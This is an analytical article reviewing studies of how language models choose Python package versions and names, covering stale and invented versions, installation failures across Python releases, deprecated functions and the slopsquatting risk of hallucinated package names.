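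Thirty of the 44 modules ran faster than the packages they replaced or took at most twice as long. But a team that replaces a package has to maintain the replacement, which may behave differently. On human-written tests that the models had not seen, the module for YAML, a configuration format, passed all 67, while the one for Markdown passed 80 of 110. Ding and Stevens recommend replacing simple utilities that have a narrow, stable set of functions, and keeping packages that do heavy computation in compiled code or offer many features.

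One of the BigCodeBench tasks is a case where the standard library is enough. It asks for a dictionary that gives each of several letters a list of random integers, and then for the mean of each list. This does it:

```python
import random
from statistics import mean

def letter_means(letters):
    lists = {c: [random.randint(0, 100) for _ in range(5)]
             for c in letters}
    return {c: mean(numbers) for c, numbers in lists.items()}
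```

Using `np.mean` would not make the code shorter and would require NumPy. NumPy's speed would matter with millions of numbers, but not with five per letter. The prompt in the study by Twist and colleagues nevertheless required an external library for this task.

Encrypting a file is the opposite case. Python's standard library has no implementation of AES, the usual cipher, so a model that avoids packages would have to write its own. Ding and Stevens's module of this kind passes their tests, but in pure Python it ran 300 to 17,000 times slower than the PyCryptodome package. Their faster version uses OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, so it still relies on other people's code.

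Security is a bigger problem than speed when generated code implements its own cipher. Code can encrypt correctly while its running time leaks information about the key, so tests that compare outputs can't show that a cipher is secure. Few users could spot such a flaw in generated code, but specialists have at least looked for it in an established package. The sensible answer here imports PyCryptodome and includes `pip install pycryptodome`, since the import name, `Crypto`, would not lead the user to the right package.

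## Whether models write a version number, and which release they name

For *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (May 2026), Chengjie Wang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave ten models 1,000 programming questions, a set they call PinTrace. They asked for version numbers along with the code, which a bare `pip install pycryptodome` would leave out. How often the models complied depended heavily on where the prompt asked for the number. The releases the models named usually came out more than a year before their training data ended.

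### How PinTrace works

The questions come from Stack Overflow and date from January 2020 to January 2026. Each has an accepted answer with Python code that imports a third-party package. Because Wang and colleagues also wanted to study security, they kept only packages with at least one entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. That left 405,707 questions. A random sample of these would have been mostly pandas and NumPy questions, so they picked 1,000 that cover many packages, 267 in all. Even so, pandas appears in 142 questions and NumPy in 123, while all but five packages appear in 26 or fewer.

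The set includes only packages with a recorded vulnerability, which rules out many new and obscure ones. Models probably know less about the releases of those excluded packages, so the version numbers they give may look better on PinTrace than they would across PyPI as a whole.

The ten models came out between April 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closed, and the other seven have downloadable weights. Each model answered every question once under each of two prompts:

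- The comment prompt asked for a version number beside each third-party import, as in `import requests  # version==2.31.0`.
- The file prompt asked for the code together with a requirements.txt file listing each dependency with a version constraint.

The file prompt allowed ranges, such as `requests>=2.31.0`, while the comment prompt asked for one exact version. Because pip doesn't read comments in Python code, a version written in a comment doesn't affect what pip installs until somebody copies it into a command or a file.

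Where a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release on PyPI as of February 2026, which imitates an unpinned install at that time. This let them test every answer, but it mixes versions the model named with versions the package manager would have installed. The researchers filled in about 94% of the versions in GPT-5.4's files this way, so the paper's vulnerability and compatibility results for those files mostly describe the newest releases.

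The same mixing seems to affect the paper's list of the vulnerable versions that models "specified" most often under the comment prompt. Django 6.0.1 is first, with 400 uses across all ten models. But Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the listed knowledge cutoffs of nine of the models, and the paper reports elsewhere that GPT-5.4 wrote no version newer than its cutoff. Most of those 400 uses almost certainly come from the substitution rule.

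### How often the models gave a version

The rates below are shares of library uses, where a library use is one mention of a third-party package in an answer.

| Model | Version given, comment prompt | Version given, file prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.18% | 6.45% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.16% | 40.49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.26% | 8.48% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91.15% | 19.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.43% | 15.45% |
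| Kimi K2.5 | 71.89% | 45.91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.26% | 51.34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.29% | 43.49% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.92% | 7.69% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.83% | 59.19% |

Together, the ten models gave versions 74% of the time with comments and 31% of the time in files. Nine of the ten gave them less often in files, and GPT-5.4 had the widest gap, at almost 89 percentage points. Qwen3-30B did the opposite, with the lowest rate of the ten for comments and the highest for files. It is the smallest of the models, but neither size nor model family obviously explains the reversal. Qwen3-235B, a larger model of the same generation, followed the majority pattern.

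Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between the two formats. The comment prompt gives the model a pattern with a place for the version number, and leaving that place empty would look wrong. A requirements.txt file with bare package names is valid and common. This explanation is reasonable for nine of the models, but it predicts the opposite of what Qwen3-30B did.

According to the paper's description, the file prompt instructed models to list each dependency "with a version specifier". If the wording was that direct, GPT-5.4 failed to follow it for 94% of its library uses, which would be odd for a model that followed the comment prompt 95% of the time. The file prompt may have been less explicit than the description suggests. Rerunning it with an explicit demand for a version on every line would show how much of the gap comes from wording. Until then, the 6.45% is poor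 evidence that GPT-5.4 prefers unpinned dependencies.

Both prompts bring up versions before the model has written anything, so they don't resemble an ordinary chat. In the 2023 conversations that included an install command, ChatGPT gave a detectable version unprompted at most 6% of the time. The paper calls what it measures "spontaneous version-annotation behavior", which is fair for the choice of release, since the prompts left that to the model, but not for the decision to give a version at all. A user who just asks for a script that downloads a web page shouldn't expect GPT-5.4 to annotate 95% of the imports.

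### Which releases the models named

For the comment prompt, Wang and colleagues looked up when each named version came out. Each model's median release date was 9 to 31 months before its knowledge cutoff. The paper gives enough detail to date the median for five models:

| Model | Listed knowledge cutoff | Median release date of versions named | Release lag at cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2024 (self-reported) | July 2023 | 9 months |
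| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | about April 2024 | about 16 months |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 (self-reported) | May 2023 | 19 months |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 (self-reported) | March 2023 | 21 months |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 (self-reported) | June 2023 | 31 months |

The training cutoffs are the weak part of this measurement. The researchers found no official date for six of the ten models, so they asked those models. The answers are unreliable because a model may not have good information about its own training. Both ends of the 9-to-31-month range depend on such answers.

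Kimi K2.5's stated cutoff is the most doubtful. Moonshot AI released the model in January 2026, 21 months after that cutoff, and the model wrote 95 version numbers that came out after it. The paper treats these as lucky guesses, but a later true cutoff would explain them at least as well. In that case, the real lag is longer than nine months.

Models do seem to guess version numbers, though. Six models with listed cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025 named NumPy 2.2.5, which was released in April 2025. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, has an official cutoff of August 2024. Meta released it in early April 2025, so it is very unlikely to have learned about NumPy 2.2.5 from its training data. NumPy's version numbers follow a regular pattern, which a model can continue without knowing what the developers will publish.

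The release dates are more informative than the lag because they don't depend on the cutoffs. Four of the five median dates in the table fall between March and July 2023, although the listed cutoffs for those four models are up to 21 months apart. More recent training data evidently didn't make the Qwen models name much newer releases. The versions were also older when users saw them than the lag suggests, since people keep using a model long after its cutoff. In February 2026, the date of the study's copy of the PyPI records, the median releases were about 22 to 35 months old.

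The models' choices also cluster on a few releases. Together, the ten models named 2.31.0 in 75% of their version comments for requests, a package for fetching web pages, and 3.14.0 in 73% of those for Django REST framework. The most common choices for NumPy (1.24.3) and Django (4.2.0) each appeared in 43% of the comments for that package. Each model answered each question only once under each prompt, so the results don't show how much a model's choice would vary if a user asked again.

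### Why the numbers are old

Wang and colleagues propose that models name old releases because old releases appear more often in training text. A version that has been out for years appears in many tutorials, forum answers and requirements files, while one released a month before the cutoff has hardly any mentions. The theory fits the agreement between models from different companies. It also fits the similar medians of the two Qwen3 models, even though one uses about seven times as many parameters as the other to process each word.

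How long a version was the newest probably matters too. Requests 2.31.0 was the newest release for a year from May 2023, and Django REST framework 3.14.0 was the newest for about 18 months. Anyone who recorded their installed packages during those periods would have written down these numbers. NumPy 1.24.3 was the newest release for only about two months, but version 2.13 of TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning package, required NumPy 1.24.3 or older, which may have put 1.24.3 into many files. If so, the models tend to give version numbers that people wrote down often, and those are usually old.

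Nobody has checked this against training text, however, and other explanations are possible. About three-quarters of the PinTrace questions date from 2020 to 2022, and code from that period may need an old release. This can't be the whole explanation, because the typical version named came out in 2023, after most of the questions. Developers also train models partly on text from earlier models, so a new model could repeat the version numbers that earlier ones gave most often. That would also lead models from different companies to give the same versions.

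A few developers publish all the text they train on, so researchers could count how often each release of `requests` appears in it and directly test whether those counts predict the model's choices better than release dates do. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on the same documents, but with one version number replaced by another in the second set, and check whether the answers change accordingly. PinTrace would allow a rough check of whether the questions' age matters, since it has 313 questions from 2020 and 40 from 2025, but the paper's main results pool them.

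On OpenAI's forum, the user wa complained about the problem in *ChatGPT suggests library versions that are 12-24 months old*. A reply gave the same explanation, attributing the problem to "commonly seen patterns, which often means older, widely used versions", but without data. The paper cites this thread as part of its disclosure to model providers, so the thread isn't an independent observation.

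### Versions that never existed

Under the comment prompt, Wang and colleagues could not match 2,998 version strings to a release on PyPI, which they report as 11.23% of library uses. They class 2,757 of these as version hallucinations, meaning that the package is real but never had that release. In the other 241 cases, they could not find the package name, partly because their table of import names had gaps. Some of those names may work. For instance, pip treats `scikit_learn`, one of the paper's examples, as the same name as scikit-learn.

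The 11.23% understates how often a written version was wrong, because it is a share of all library uses, including those for which the model gave no version. The models wrote about 20,000 versions under this prompt, and 2,757 of them, or about 14%, were hallucinated.

The choice of denominator also seems to explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Qwen3-30B has the lowest invalid rate of any model in the text, at 7.32%, but the highest in the results table, at 20.61%. The first figure appears to be a share of all library uses, and the second a share of the versions written. Qwen3-30B wrote few versions, which kept the first figure low, but those versions were invalid more often than other models' were. GPT-5.4 had the lowest invalid rate by the second measure, at 8.71%.

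Many of these errors are near misses. Three models repeatedly wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0` for OpenCV, an image-processing library, 46 times in all. OpenCV itself did have a release 4.8.0, but the Python package adds a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. The truncated version therefore looks right to anyone who knows OpenCV, and pip still rejects it:

```text
opencv-python==4.8.0       no such release
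opencv-python==4.8.0.76    installs that release
opencv-python==4.8.0.*     installs the newest 4.8.0 release
```

A version number with a missing or extra part can still be valid. pip ignores trailing zeros when it compares versions, so `django==4.2.0`, the Django version the models name most often, installs the release published as 4.2. OpenCV's fourth number is not zero, so pip can't match a version that leaves it out.

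Invalid versions were much rarer in the requirements.txt files, at about 3% of the versions written, by the paper's counts. The paper attributes this partly to its substitution rule, since the newest release always exists. But the percentages in its table appear to count only versions that the models wrote, so the rule may not explain the low rate. Version ranges may be a better explanation. For example, pip can find a suitable release for `opencv-python>=4.8.0` even though there is no release 4.8.0.

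### Sonatype's upgrade suggestions

A widely quoted figure for invented versions comes from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells software that recommends dependency upgrades. Its *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 named a version that didn't exist in 27.76% of 36,870 upgrade suggestions. The packages came from business applications and from four registries: Maven Central, npm, PyPI and NuGet, which serves Microsoft's .NET platform. GPT-5 received each package's name and current version and returned a recommended version, a confidence level and a short reason. It had no access to the registries.

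This is roughly twice the PinTrace rate, but the task was harder. A model annotating an import can name any release from its training data, but an upgrade has to be newer than the current version, which may already be the newest release in that data. The applications dated from June to August 2025, so some of them probably used releases that weren't in GPT-5's training data. For those, GPT-5 could either keep the current version or guess the next number.

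GPT-5 invented versions less often when it stated higher confidence: in 1.69% of its high-confidence suggestions, 19.20% of its medium-confidence ones and 47.38% of its low-confidence ones. Sonatype warns that the model makes dangerous mistakes "with high confidence", but only 23 of the 10,235 invented versions had that label. Sonatype also calls GPT-5 98% accurate when highly confident, but "accurate" here only means that the version exists, and it may still be a bad upgrade. Fewer than 4% of the suggestions were high-confidence, so a user who accepted only those would get little help.

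Newer models invent fewer versions. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* repeated the test with six more models on about 37,000 packages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a version in around one suggestion in four, about the same rate as GPT-5, while the best newer models did so in about 6%. Over the same period, the share of answers recommending keeping the current version rose from about 17% to 33%. Sonatype concludes that the models became more cautious rather than better informed about versions.

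Its figures don't quite support that. Invented versions fell by around 20 percentage points, and "no change" answers rose by about 16. Caution could explain most of the improvement only if nearly every additional "no change" answer replaced an invented version. That seems unlikely, because some of the packages had gone months or years without a new release, so keeping the current version was correct. The newer models can probably recall more versions, or at least guess better.

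Sonatype reports no invented versions among its own recommendations, but this follows from its product's design, which picks from lists of published releases. The company also has an interest in showing that models need live package data. Still, package registries record which versions exist, so counting invented versions requires less judgment than Sonatype's security scores do.

### Whether a suggestion gives the latest release

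What the model writes decides whether the user gets the latest release. On a machine that doesn't yet have requests, the possibilities are:

| What the model writes | What pip installs |
|---|---|
| `pip install requests` | the newest stable release that supports the installed Python |
| `pip install "requests>=2.31.0"` | normally the same release |
| `pip install requests==2.31.0` | 2.31.0, from May 2023 |
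| `import requests  # version==2.31.0` | nothing, until the user runs an install command |

When a model suggests a package without a version number, pip installs the newest release. Version numbers that models write from memory are usually old. A minimum version may be years out of date, but it still lets pip choose the newest release.

When the version number is in a comment, as in the last line of the table, a user who runs `pip install requests` gets the newest release, while one who copies the number gets 2.31.0.

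In GPT-5.4's answers to a set of 1,000 questions, most of the package names that its files listed without a version number would have fetched the newest releases of early 2026. Half of the published versions in its comments on the same questions dated from about April 2024 or earlier.

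## Whether the suggested package works with the code and the project

A release can exist, belong to the right package and still fail on the user's machine. To work, it has to be compatible with three things:

- The version of the language. Many Python packages contain compiled code, and their authors upload ready-built files, called wheels, for each version of Python they support. If a release has no wheel for the user's Python, pip tries to build the package from source code, which often fails.
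- The other packages in the project. The one release in the environment has to suit every other package that uses it.
- The functions that the code calls. The release has to contain them, and they have to accept the arguments that the code passes.

Installing the newest release of a package doesn't guarantee that it will work with the code or the project. The release may have dropped a function the code uses, need a newer version of a dependency than the rest of the project allows, or have no wheel yet for a recent version of Python. A pin only determines which release is installed, and a model that writes one from memory hasn't run the code with that release.

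### A function that pandas removed

Suppose a user asks how to add a row to a table, and the model answers with this code:

```python
import pandas as pd

sales = pd.DataFrame({"month": ["Jan"], "units": [40]})
new_row = {"month": "Feb", "units": 55}
sales = sales.append(new_row, ignore_index=True)
```

The last line worked for years. In version 1.4, pandas deprecated `DataFrame.append`, which still worked but printed a warning. Version 2.0 removed it, so after an unpinned install on a fresh machine, the program stops with an error.

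On Python 3.12, pip usually fails to install pandas 1.5.3, the last release before 2.0, so pinning that version is not a reliable fix. That release came out in January 2023, nine months before Python 3.12, and has no wheel for it, so pip tries to build pandas from source.

The pinned pandas 1.5.3 installs on Python 3.11, but the program can still crash. pandas 1.5.3 sets a minimum version of NumPy but no maximum, so pip also installs the newest NumPy that supports the user's Python. NumPy 2.0 changed how compiled packages connect to it, so pandas 1.5.3 fails on import. The user has to add a second constraint, `"numpy<2"`.

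Rewriting the last line avoids all of this:

```python
sales = pd.concat([sales, pd.DataFrame([new_row])], ignore_index=True)
```

`pd.concat` exists in both old and new releases of pandas.

| Setup on a fresh machine | Python | NumPy | Function in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest pandas, Python 3.12, `append` | compatible | compatible | missing |
| pandas 1.5.3, Python 3.12, `append` | no wheel, build usually fails | not reached | present |
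| pandas 1.5.3, Python 3.11, `append` | compatible | import fails | present |
| pandas 1.5.3 and `numpy<2`, Python 3.11, `append` | compatible | compatible | present |
| Newest pandas, Python 3.12, `concat` | compatible | compatible | present |

The rewrite is better for a new program, but the two constraints may suit an old project that already runs on Python 3.11 and calls `append` in 200 places.

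### How often the versions worked in PinTrace

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* checked whether the package versions that ten models gave for its 1,000 Stack Overflow questions worked with the models' code. For each answer, the researchers installed every package at the stated version in a fresh Python 3.12 environment. They then ran ty, a type checker, which reads code without running it and reports problems such as calls to functions that the installed release doesn't have. An answer counted as compatible if every package installed and ty reported no problems.

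When the models wrote versions in comments, between 19.7% (MiniMax M2.5) and 63.2% (GPT-5.4) of their answers passed. When they wrote a requirements.txt file, between 45.3% (Llama 4 Scout) and 66.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) passed. Answers with a file passed more often largely because the researchers had filled in most of the versions in the files with the newest releases, so the comparison is mostly between versions the models recalled and the newest ones.

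Installation was the leading cause of failure and, with comments, accounted for 60% of the 5,906 failures across the ten models. The most common specific problem was a conflict, where no set of packages could meet the requirements of the stated versions (84 to 249 answers per model). Invented version numbers may also explain many failures, but the paper's breakdown doesn't count them separately.

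Missing functions, missing modules and wrong argument types made up another 20% of the failures. This probably understates how often the code doesn't match the release, because when a package fails to install, the code may also call functions that the release doesn't have.

A failed check doesn't always mean a bad version. MiniMax M2.5 had 337 answers with invalid Python syntax, which no change of version would fix. The paper also applies the check to tasks from BigCodeBench, which come with tests, and there ty rejected many answers that passed. For GPT-5.4, these false alarms made up 8.15% of all tasks and about 36% of the answers that failed the check.

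The tests are better evidence, since they run the code. With versions in comments, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% of the 724 BigCodeBench tasks, and the full range was 6.5% to 48.6%. With files, it was 30.4% to 51.4%. Most of the answers with comments never got as far as a test:

| Model, versions in comments | Tasks whose tests ran, of 724 | Passed, of all tasks | Passed, of tasks whose tests ran |
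|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 703 | 48.6% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 278 | 18.2% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 113 | 7.3% | 47% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 6.5% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 173 | 8.1% | 34% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts. For all ten models, its values are within six percentage points of the corresponding figures for files. So once the tests could start, the code worked about equally often under both prompts, though the tasks that got that far may have been easier, with fewer packages. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 7.3% mainly reflects its version numbers and is a poor measure of how well it programs.

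### Old releases on new versions of Python

The result also depends heavily on the researchers' choice of Python 3.12. They repeated the BigCodeBench runs on three other versions of Python, with these shares of answers passing the installation and type check:

| Model and prompt | Python 3.8 | Python 3.10 | Python 3.12 | Python 3.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, comments | 57.56% | 90.77% | 34.19% | 13.90% |
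| Qwen3.5-397B, comments | 81.43% | 93.60% | 25.95% | 18.20% |
| GPT-5.4, comments | 9.47% | 74.78% | 78.72% | 27.80% |
| GPT-5.4, files | 2.95% | 14.76% | 91.64% | 91.14% |

DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 90.77% on Python 3.10 to 34.19% on Python 3.12. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* attributes this drop to Python 3.12's removal of distutils, a built-in module for building and installing packages. The build scripts of many old package releases need distutils.

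The missing distutils module is probably only part of the explanation. On the Stack Overflow questions, it caused 8 to 134 installation failures per model, fewer than version conflicts did overall. It also can't explain why GPT-5.4 fell from 78.72% on Python 3.12 to 27.80% on 3.14, since both versions lack it. A more general reason is that package authors build wheels for the Python versions that exist when they publish. An old release therefore has no wheel for a newer Python and must be built from source, and if the build fails, so does the installation.

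That would also explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better than the others on Python 3.12, which came out in October 2023. Of the five models with known medians, only GPT-5.4 named package releases whose median date was later than Python 3.12's.

GPT-5.4's 2.95% for files on Python 3.8 doesn't reflect what an ordinary user would see when the model leaves versions out. The researchers filled in the exact number of the newest release, and many of those releases no longer support Python 3.8. Given only the package name, pip would normally have installed an older release that does.

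When they wrote versions in comments, six of the ten models did better on the static check with Python 3.10 than with 3.8, but worse on the tests. The paper's claim that the two results always moved in the same direction is therefore wrong. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, rose from 81.43% to 93.60% on the check while its test pass rate fell from 45.26% to 28.78%. NumPy may be the cause. Version 2 doesn't support Python 3.8, but on 3.10 pip-style installers can combine it with an old pandas, which crashes on import. A type checker wouldn't detect the crash because it doesn't run the code.

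### Whether version choice is the "primary cause"

To find out whether the chosen versions caused the installation failures, the researchers selected failures in which none of the stated versions had a known vulnerability, which left 64 to 205 answers per model. They kept the code unchanged and replaced the failing versions with releases up to three places earlier or later in the package's history, trying at most 40 combinations per answer.

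Switching to a neighbouring release fixed the installation in 746 of these 1,657 answers (45%) across all ten models, ranging from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 55% for Qwen3-30B. Of the 746 fixed answers, 526 also passed the type check, or 32% of the 1,657. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* concludes that version selection is the "primary cause" of the failures.

The experiment alone doesn't establish that. The success rate was above half for only five of the ten models, and the selected answers make up fewer than half of all installation failures. The search was also narrow, so its failures are hard to interpret. For example, it would have missed a package's first wheel for Python 3.12 if that wheel came ten releases after the one the model named.

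The conclusion is probably still right, for other reasons. The researchers wanted to rule out faults in the generated code, but installing a package doesn't run that code, which matters mainly through the packages it imports. More serious alternative explanations are a wrong package name, a missing compiler, and packages that have no compatible versions. The large differences in results between Python versions also point to old releases, as does the sharp improvement in most models' results when the researchers supplied suitable versions in the prompt.

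### Writing code for a version the user states

Many users can't choose the release because their project already depends on an old one, so they need code that works with the version they have. Writing that code is a different task from choosing a version, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for how well models write code for a stated library version. It has 328 Python problems based on documented changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt states the version, and the answers are run against hidden tests with that version installed. One problem asks for a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the argument `bw`, which that release had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and failed.

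The leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Newly added features were the hardest kind of change. The models had probably seen the releases in training, since most date from 2021 to 2023, but they had difficulty distinguishing between versions.

Every problem involves something that changed, so the failure rate of half does not apply to ordinary requests. The score also includes mistakes unrelated to versions. Testing the models on similar problems about functions that never changed could separate those mistakes from version errors.

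Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, made that comparison with newer models. They tracked the functions in 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three scientific libraries, and separated those that stayed the same from those that authors added, removed or modified. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name a function from its description, and recall its arguments. The scores below average the results of these tasks for the best models:

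| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

These scores measure whether names and arguments are correct, not whether the program works, so the rise from about 50% in GitChameleon 2.0 doesn't show how much models have improved. The gap between the columns is more useful. It is about six points for the two OpenAI models and eleven for Qwen3.5-397B, and is widest for the newest releases.

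The models worked without tools or extended reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues let three of them reason on the PyTorch tasks, scores rose, but the gap still widened at the same rate from release to release. GPT-5.5, the newest model they tested, came out in April 2026, so later models may do better.

They also report that stating the version in the prompt didn't help, whereas describing the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. This comparison scored only the name of the missing function, so their conclusion that the models are "version-oblivious" is too strong. About five-sixths of the functions in that task never changed, so the version could not have affected those answers. Even functions that do change often keep their names and take different arguments.

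The results on arguments are better evidence that the models confuse versions. When the models had to write out all of a function's arguments for a stated release, generally about 6% to 14% of what they wrote belonged to a different release.

Models are much better at writing code for particular package versions when they start from a program that works with other versions. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, adapted BigCodeBench tasks to 601 combinations of package versions. Models either wrote a program from scratch for a stated combination or converted one that worked with another. DeepSeek V3 passed all the tests on its first attempt in 24% of the tasks from scratch and 66% of the conversions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 28% and 53%. The existing program already solves the problem, so the model only has to find what changed between the versions.

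Wu and colleagues contrast these results with much higher scores on HumanEval+, where DeepSeek V3 gets 88%. But HumanEval+ consists of short exercises that are also easier for reasons unrelated to package versions. The original BigCodeBench tasks, which don't specify versions, would be a fairer comparison.

### Deprecated functions

A deprecated function still works, so whether using one is a mistake depends on the purpose. In pandas 1.5.3, `DataFrame.append` was fine for a quick analysis but a poor choice for a program meant to last.

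Wu and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on the same 82 tasks with and without allowing deprecated functions. Its conversions passed 65% of the time when these functions were allowed and 43% when they weren't, so about a third of the working conversions relied on a function that a later release might remove. For code written from scratch, the rates were 30% and 22%.

In a study of places in code where the alternatives were a deprecated function and its replacement, 37.4% of GPT-3.5's function calls were deprecated. The figure is often repeated, including in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) and *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), but it is not a share of everything the model wrote. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

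The likely cause, as with old version numbers, is that training data includes years of code written for old releases. Developers often don't update such code. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites a finding that only 22% of uses of deprecated functions are eventually replaced.

Researchers have tried to correct deprecated function calls while the model generates code. One method, ReplaceAPI, uses a list of deprecated functions and their replacements. When the model produces a function on the list, the method discards the text from that point on, inserts the replacement and lets the model continue. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* argues that the extra model calls make completion slower and more expensive. The list also has to be updated as libraries change.

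### Documentation that contradicts what a model remembers

Another approach is to put the current documentation in the prompt, but the model may then have to follow instructions that contradict its training data. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, using 11 models and 270 changes to Python libraries: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. All the changes came from releases after December 2023, later than the models' knowledge cutoffs. The best of the models was GPT-4o mini.

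With only a short description of the change, the models tried to use the new form in 75% of their answers, and 43% of those attempts ran. When they also had the full documentation, they tried in 93% of their answers, and 66% of those attempts ran. Across all 270 changes, GPT-4o mini produced code that used the new form and ran for 153 (57%) with the description alone and 195 (72%) with the documentation added.

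Documentation didn't help with everything. With it, GPT-4o mini's execution rate for modified functions fell from 78% to 70%. Telling the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the average execution rate from 66% to about 74%, a relative improvement that Ashik and colleagues give as 11.33%.

They explain the remaining failures partly as a conflict between the documentation and the models' memory, but their own breakdown gives this only limited support. With documentation, reasoning and self-checking, 195 of 2,970 answers ignored the change, and only 16% of those (about 32 answers) used the old function alone. Another 781 tried the new form and failed to run, most often because of wrong arguments. Some of those arguments may have come from memory, but others may be mistakes with an unfamiliar function, and the 97 new functions had no old form for the models to remember.

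An error message can help a model more than documentation. On GitChameleon 2.0, adding relevant documentation to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%. When Misra and colleagues instead showed the model the error from one visible test and let it try again, its score rose to 63.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 48.8% to 56.1% with documentation and to 65.9% with the error. Showing the error works well for a removed function such as `DataFrame.append`, because calling it stops the program with an error that names the function. If a new release changes what a function returns without causing an error, the model gets no signal unless a test checks the result.

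## Suggested packages that do not exist or are the wrong ones

In tests from April 2026, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named in five models' answers did not exist at the time. Most such suggestions produce an error message and waste a few minutes of the user's time. The larger worry is that a stranger can register an invented name and put malware in the package. This has happened at least once, but there is little evidence so far that anyone has been harmed.

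### Invented names and their lookalikes

A package hallucination is a package name that a model produces and that did not exist in the registry at that moment. (Version hallucinations are a separate error.) Three other cases are easy to confuse with it:

| What the model wrote | In the registry at the time? | What installing that name does |
|---|---|---|
| An invented name | no | gives an error |
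| An invented name that somebody has since registered | no | installs that person's package |
| The name of a real package that does something else | yes | installs the wrong package |
| A correct import name, such as `cv2` for opencv-python | it doesn't matter, because the import is correct | gives an error or installs something unrelated |

*PackMonitor* (2026) defines hallucination more broadly and also counts names from the wrong ecosystem, such as an npm package suggested for a Python program. Under the definition used here, such a name is a hallucination only if PyPI has no package by that name.

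The third case can be the most confusing for a user because nothing appears to go wrong at first. As Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, points out, a model asked for a tool that extracts tables from PDF files may suggest `pip install tabula`. That package exists, but it formats text tables and has had no release since November 2012. The PDF tool is tabula-py:

```text
pip install tabula       installs the text-table formatter
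pip install tabula-py    installs the PDF tool
import tabula            loads the PDF tool, if tabula-py is installed
```

The packages `tabula` and `tabula-py` conflict because both use the import name `tabula`. According to tabula-py's *FAQ*, a user who has installed `tabula` by mistake must uninstall it before installing `tabula-py`. Schipper looked up four names, including `tabula`, that an August 2026 paper had given as examples of invented packages, and found a package on PyPI under each one.

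Whether a package counts as nonexistent also depends on when somebody checks. A researcher who compares a model's answers with an old list of packages will count newly published packages as inventions. One who looks names up months later will miss invented names that somebody, possibly an attacker, has registered in the meantime.

### How slopsquatting works

An attacker can ask a model thousands of ordinary coding questions, note which of the packages it suggests don't exist, and publish malware under those names. A user who later asks a similar question may get the same name, run the install command and fetch the attacker's package, which can run its own code during installation. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term for this attack, slopsquatting, to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The older trick of typosquatting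 relies on people's typing errors instead.

For the attack to work, the model has to repeat the name, the registry has to accept it, and somebody has to install the package. Registries don't accept every name. On npm, only the owner of a scope, such as `@opentelemetry/`, can publish packages whose names begin with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist. The program would have failed, but no outsider could have registered the name.

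### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models, testing all 16 in Python and 14 in JavaScript. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

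The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the registries' January 2024 lists. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Few of these names came from install commands. The researchers had told the models to write code with as little explanation as possible, and only 7% of the output contained `pip install` or `npm install`. They therefore also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages would help with the original task. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, install commands supplied 1,381 of the 76,313 names. Fifty-two of those 1,381 names (3.8%) did not exist, close to the model's rate for all names.

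Most of the invented names were not misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues counted the character changes needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were within two changes, and 48.6% needed six or more. Real JavaScript packages made up 8.7% of the names, some of which also fall into those groups. Only 0.17% were packages that had once existed on PyPI and since disappeared.

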